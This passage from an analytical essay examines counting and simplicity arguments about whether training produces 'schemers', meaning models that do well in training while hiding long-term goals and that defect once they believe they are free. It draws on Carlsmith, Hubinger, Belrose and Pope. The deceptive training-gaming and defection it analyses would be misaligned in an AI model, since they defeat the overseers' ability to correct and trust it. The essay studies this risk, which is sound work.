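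A mechanistic definition can separate the motives directly, but a goal component alone doesn't make a model a schemer. A model that wants paperclips in the distant future and doesn't know it is in training has the same goal component as a paperclip schemer. To identify a schemer from its internals, we need to show that it has a long-term goal, that it understands its training, and that it behaves well because of reasoning that connects the two. These internals can change during training. Carlsmith suggests that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time, and that training might then fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The model would behave exactly as before, but without an ulterior motive.

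Researchers could in principle test for the reasoning by overwriting the internal state that encodes the model's belief that it is still in training with one that encodes the belief that it is free to act, then seeing whether it defects. But to record the second state, they would need an input that convinces the model it is free, which they may not be able to produce. Otherwise they would have to construct the state themselves, which would require knowing how the model represents that belief.

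### Counting functions or counting weights

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject the counting argument altogether and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They begin by parodying the argument. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are "more" memorizers, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that fails to generalize.

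Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function that gets the 992 training sums right can give any answer to the rest, so a typical one gets about 0.005% of them right. Yet networks trained on the task do generalize, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalize better. Belrose and Pope blame this mismatch on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when nothing is known to favor any of them.

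The parody defeats arguments that count functions. The posterior weights each function by the volume of all the weights that compute it, rather than equally, and many functions get no volume at all. Belrose and Pope calculate that it takes about 179 megabytes to specify a single function from pairs to answers. A network with fewer than about 45 million weights, at 32 bits each, therefore can't represent most of the functions in their count. Belrose and Pope also cite experiments that found badly generalizing networks close to good ones in parameter space, but we can infer little about the volume of such networks from the fact that they exist.

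In the discussion below their essay, Hubinger replied with an example. Suppose that the data points lie on a line. Many programs draw this line, because we can add comments or junk to the shortest one without changing what it does. Once we count all of these, they outnumber the programs that memorize the points and do something else in between, even though there seem to be countless ways to do that and only one way to continue the line.

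*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) reports that Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always counted parameterizations, or settings of the weights. The essay disputes this because Hubinger also agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do such a count. It says a repaired argument would have to estimate the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming, accounting for all the ways to implement each function and the symmetries of the architecture.

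Hubinger's talk supports both readings. When someone asked whether "model space" meant behavior or parameters, Hubinger said he usually meant either the weights or the functions they compute over all inputs. He acknowledged that several weight settings can implement one function but called the match between the two spaces "pretty close". But even a small tanh network can have billions of settings for the same function, so "one Christ" can't be a count of weight settings. His simplicity argument, however, concerns how much a model must specify in its weights, which is at least the right kind of quantity. To get from code length to volume, he relies on Mingard and colleagues, who compared functions on test images, not goals.

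The newest contribution to this dispute, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), approaches it through Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord of a circle that has an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw the chord. Counting goals is like choosing one of these methods without a reason, because it reduces a complicated network to a single feature and assumes that this feature is evenly distributed.

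The paradox largely doesn't apply to parameter space, because engineers draw the starting weights from a distribution they choose. That distribution specifies a sampling method, as a die does. Belrose and Pope reject the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. They argue that even if the proposal were right, it wouldn't justify counting goals, because behavior is more fundamental than goals. But weights are more fundamental than either, since they determine how a network behaves and whether it has a goal component.

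A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* does count weights. Some fraction of the possible weight settings for an enormous language model would give a superintelligent network, and the commenter expects a vanishingly small fraction of those networks to be friendly. The author accepts this as a more reasonable starting point but replies that almost none of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and yet evolution produces legs easily. The analogy is fair, but the posterior already includes selection by the training data. The relevant fraction is therefore the share of volume that friendly networks occupy among networks that do well in training, and neither side has an estimate of it.

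### What happens when many goals are pooled?

Carlsmith's count depends on adding up many goals that each lead to scheming. We can pool them with the rule for combining implementations, under which even a large number of goals adds surprisingly little. For illustration, Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. The logarithm of that ratio is $100 \log 2$, or about 69 nats. With a million samples, the non-schemers could cancel this advantage if their learning coefficient $\lambda$ were lower by about 5. Carlsmith similarly notes that if each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome the ratio.

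But this treats each goal as a separate copy with its own small neighborhood in parameter space. Steven Byrnes suggests a better picture in a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. In his example, one program contains the line "The goal is helpfulness", and another contains only "The goal is" and reads whatever happens to follow in memory. The second program is shorter, and it covers a huge number of goals because the unspecified part can be anything. Counting the goals and measuring the program's simplicity are two ways to describe how much the program leaves unspecified.

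Something similar could happen in a network. Once a schemer has decided to play along, the content of its long-term goal no longer affects how it behaves in training. Hubinger infers that nothing in training pushes that goal to change, apart from regularization, which pulls weights toward simpler settings. Carlsmith relays an objection he first heard from Katja Grace, that the goal might then drift from one schemer-like goal to another. The loss is flat along the weights that encode the goal, so they add nothing to $\lambda$. An aligned model has to get the corresponding weights right, and each can add as much as 1/2 to $\lambda$.

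This is the strongest form of the counting argument. It doesn't use the principle of indifference, and the parody doesn't apply to it, since the same reasoning about volume explains why networks generalize. If the goals form a continuous family, $\lambda$ already includes their number, and adding it again would count it twice. If they are separate solutions, their number affects only the constant term.

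Pooling helps the aligned side too. In the comments on his talk, Hubinger says there is approximately one internally aligned model, because its objective has to match exactly what its trainers want. Charlie Steiner replied that there are several ways to extrapolate what a person would want, though he agreed that deceptive models would be far more varied. Aligned models may also have free weights, for example in the parts that would handle situations that didn't come up in training.

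Counting many goals in the pool is legitimate only for models that can already scheme. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay brings up the platform game in which agents ran to the end of the level until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels. The agents then learned to go to the coin, although astronomically many strange rules would also fit those levels. Byrnes replies that such agents can't scheme, so each new training level rules out more goals. A model that understands its training can pass any new test with any long-term goal, so more tests don't narrow down its goals.

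Belrose and Pope also argue from known inductive biases. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallow ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. These claims are the right kind of evidence because they are about volume, but Belrose and Pope give them only a few lines. The point about shallow networks is also weaker if a model can write out its reasoning step by step before it acts.

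The fact that trained networks generalize can't replace this evidence. As Carlsmith replied, it shows that training tends to produce networks with some property that memorizers lack, but not whether schemers lack it too. A schemer needn't resemble a network that has memorized 992 sums, because it understands the world as well as an aligned model does and pursues the same goal in training as afterward.

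### Does a simple goal make a simple model?

Hubinger's simplicity argument compares objectives, but training selects whole networks. He therefore has to assume that the objective is a separate part of the network and that the rest of the network stays the same when the objective changes.

The best case for this assumption starts from the fact that we want models to accomplish many different tasks, which requires general machinery for working out how to achieve an outcome. That machinery can serve different goals equally well. Whatever its goal, a model also needs an accurate picture of the world, including of what its trainers want. If training pushes all good models toward the same machinery and knowledge, most of the complexity cancels when we compare two models, leaving the difference in their goals.

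Even then, the difference may be small. In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk points out that a schemer plans to do well at the training objective, so it has to represent that objective in its world model and needs some internal pointer to it. An aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal without storing a second description of what the trainers want, so its objective might be no more complex than the schemer's.

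Carlsmith makes the same point with an analogy. The Japanese aesthetic concept of wabi-sabi is presumably more complex than the concept of pleasure, but once you have learned both, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters. He then estimates an upper limit on the difference. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to give each its own label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, which is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the advantage of a simpler goal may be very small.

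Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on why simplicity matters, and Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons. A simpler goal might free parameters for other uses and so raise the model's reward. In that case, what matters is the fraction of the model's capacity, and 50 out of a trillion is negligible. Alternatively, training might favor simpler models even at equal reward. The model's total size is then irrelevant, because the parameters that both models share cancel out when the two are compared.

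We can see how much difference this makes by putting the parts of the argument into the free energy formula. Let $r$ be the number of weights that an aligned model must set precisely to aim at the intended goal, and $s$ the number that a schemer must set precisely for its extra reasoning. Let $f$ be the share of settings of the schemer's free weights that give it a goal that leads to scheming, and $\Delta L$ the extra training loss that scheming causes. If everything else is equal and each precise weight adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, then

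$$\log \frac{p_n(\text{schemers})}{p_n(\text{aligned})} \approx \frac{r - s}{2}\,\log n \;+\; \log f \;-\; n\,\Delta L.$$

An advantage that is a negligible share of capacity can still produce a very large ratio of volumes. With $r = 50$, a million samples, and the other quantities at their most favorable to scheming ($s = 0$, $f = 1$, $\Delta L = 0$), schemers have an advantage of 345 nats, or a factor of about $10^{150}$. If each of the 50 weights only needed to have the correct sign, the factor would still be $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, though it would not grow with the data.

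It can also disappear easily. If the extra reasoning takes 50 precise weights, the first term is zero. Hubinger thinks it takes almost none, because a schemer can use its existing planning ability to work out what to do each time, which takes more computation but not more weights. Carlsmith thinks it might take some. A schemer has to keep checking during training whether it is time to defect. An error in this check could make the model defect too early and lose reward, so those weights are not free. The routine for what to do after defecting never runs in training, so its weights may well be free.

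The extra loss can matter even more. Over a million samples, an average extra loss of only 0.00035 per sample cancels the 345 nats. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than a simpler goal helps it, especially if engineers put models under time pressure or set convincing traps. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models need more computation, but he expects engineers to avoid training methods that strongly favor fast models, because such methods lead to worse generalization. In a network with a fixed number of layers, the posterior has no separate term for speed, so slow reasoning counts against a schemer only if it raises the loss or needs more precisely set weights.

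Hubinger describes the difficulty of alignment as the number of bits by which we are "underwater". He thinks 10 bits might be easy to overcome and 10,000 might require fundamentally different training methods. At a million samples, 10 bits corresponds to $r - s = 1$ in the formula, and 10,000 bits to about 1,000. He says it is unclear where we are in this range, or whether we are even within it. Researchers have estimated learning coefficients for agents that seek corners and cheese, but those agents can't scheme, and the estimates don't give values for $r$ or $s$.

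### When the goal is not a separate part

The formula also assumes that the complexities of the parts add up. Learning coefficients add when each part contributes its own term to the loss, but not when the parts interact. In $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, each weight contributes 1/2 and the total is 1, while in the earlier example of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ the total is only 1/2. A goal affects behavior only through the planner, and a planner only through what the model knows about the world, so the parts of a real network probably interact a great deal.

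Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has separate parts for its goal and its skills. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully separate goal is inefficient, because the model has to keep information that would be useful for other goals and can't take shortcuts that suit the goal it has. If training rewards those shortcuts, the network will mix its goal with its skills. Changing the goal would then mean changing much of the network, and we could infer little about the network's $\lambda$ from how simple the goal is to state in words. Carlsmith also allows for such models, which he calls "messy", and doubts that we should rely on the picture of training inserting a goal into a slot.

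Even a model with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any general sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The classifier's score is an explicit objective, but the chosen plan depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If the language model proposed vastly more plans, they expect the system would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever without operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would make such a plan score especially well.

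The example shows that finding an objective inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do, which weakens both the goal-component rule and the argument for scheming. It doesn't show that separate goals are impossible. The hospital system doesn't represent its own training or plan beyond the operation, whereas Carlsmith's models are assumed to pursue goals coherently and understand their situation. One example of a system without those abilities can't settle how training would build them.

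Belrose and Pope prefer to treat goals as summaries of behavior. They argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would change in some possible scenario. This means behavior also counts in scenarios that training never included, where a schemer and an aligned model can differ. Their view does away with goals as separate objects inside the network, but it doesn't settle how much of parameter space consists of networks that would defect.

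Hubinger's argument also implies that if training selects strongly for the simplest long-term goal, whatever path it takes, the model should end up with the goal that is simplest to represent, even if that goal is unrelated to the training tasks. A model trained to collect gold coins could end up wanting to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this implausible and thinks a goal related to the training, such as getting gold things forever, is more likely. He adds that if goals that come up often in training are also simpler for the network to adopt, this also favors the intended goal, since few things come up in training more often.

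If the outcome depends on the route that training takes, we would expect the model's goal to be related to the training. Hubinger and Carlsmith both make arguments of this kind. In Hubinger's version, a model first learns rough proxies for what its trainers want. Once it understands its training, gradient descent turns one of those proxies into a long-term goal. This single change gives the model a reason to do everything its trainers want, so Hubinger expects it to be a shorter route to high reward than correcting the proxy bit by bit. Kirk objects that the change may not be so simple, since the model must already be able to plan over long periods.

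That disagreement is about which region training reaches first, so the volumes of the final regions don't settle it. This argument still needs a rule for identifying goals, because it claims that a model can keep a proxy goal from early in training even after all its behavior in training matches what its trainers want. Behavior on the training inputs can't show that the proxy goal is still there, so researchers would need either an input that leads the model to act on it or a way to find it inside the network.
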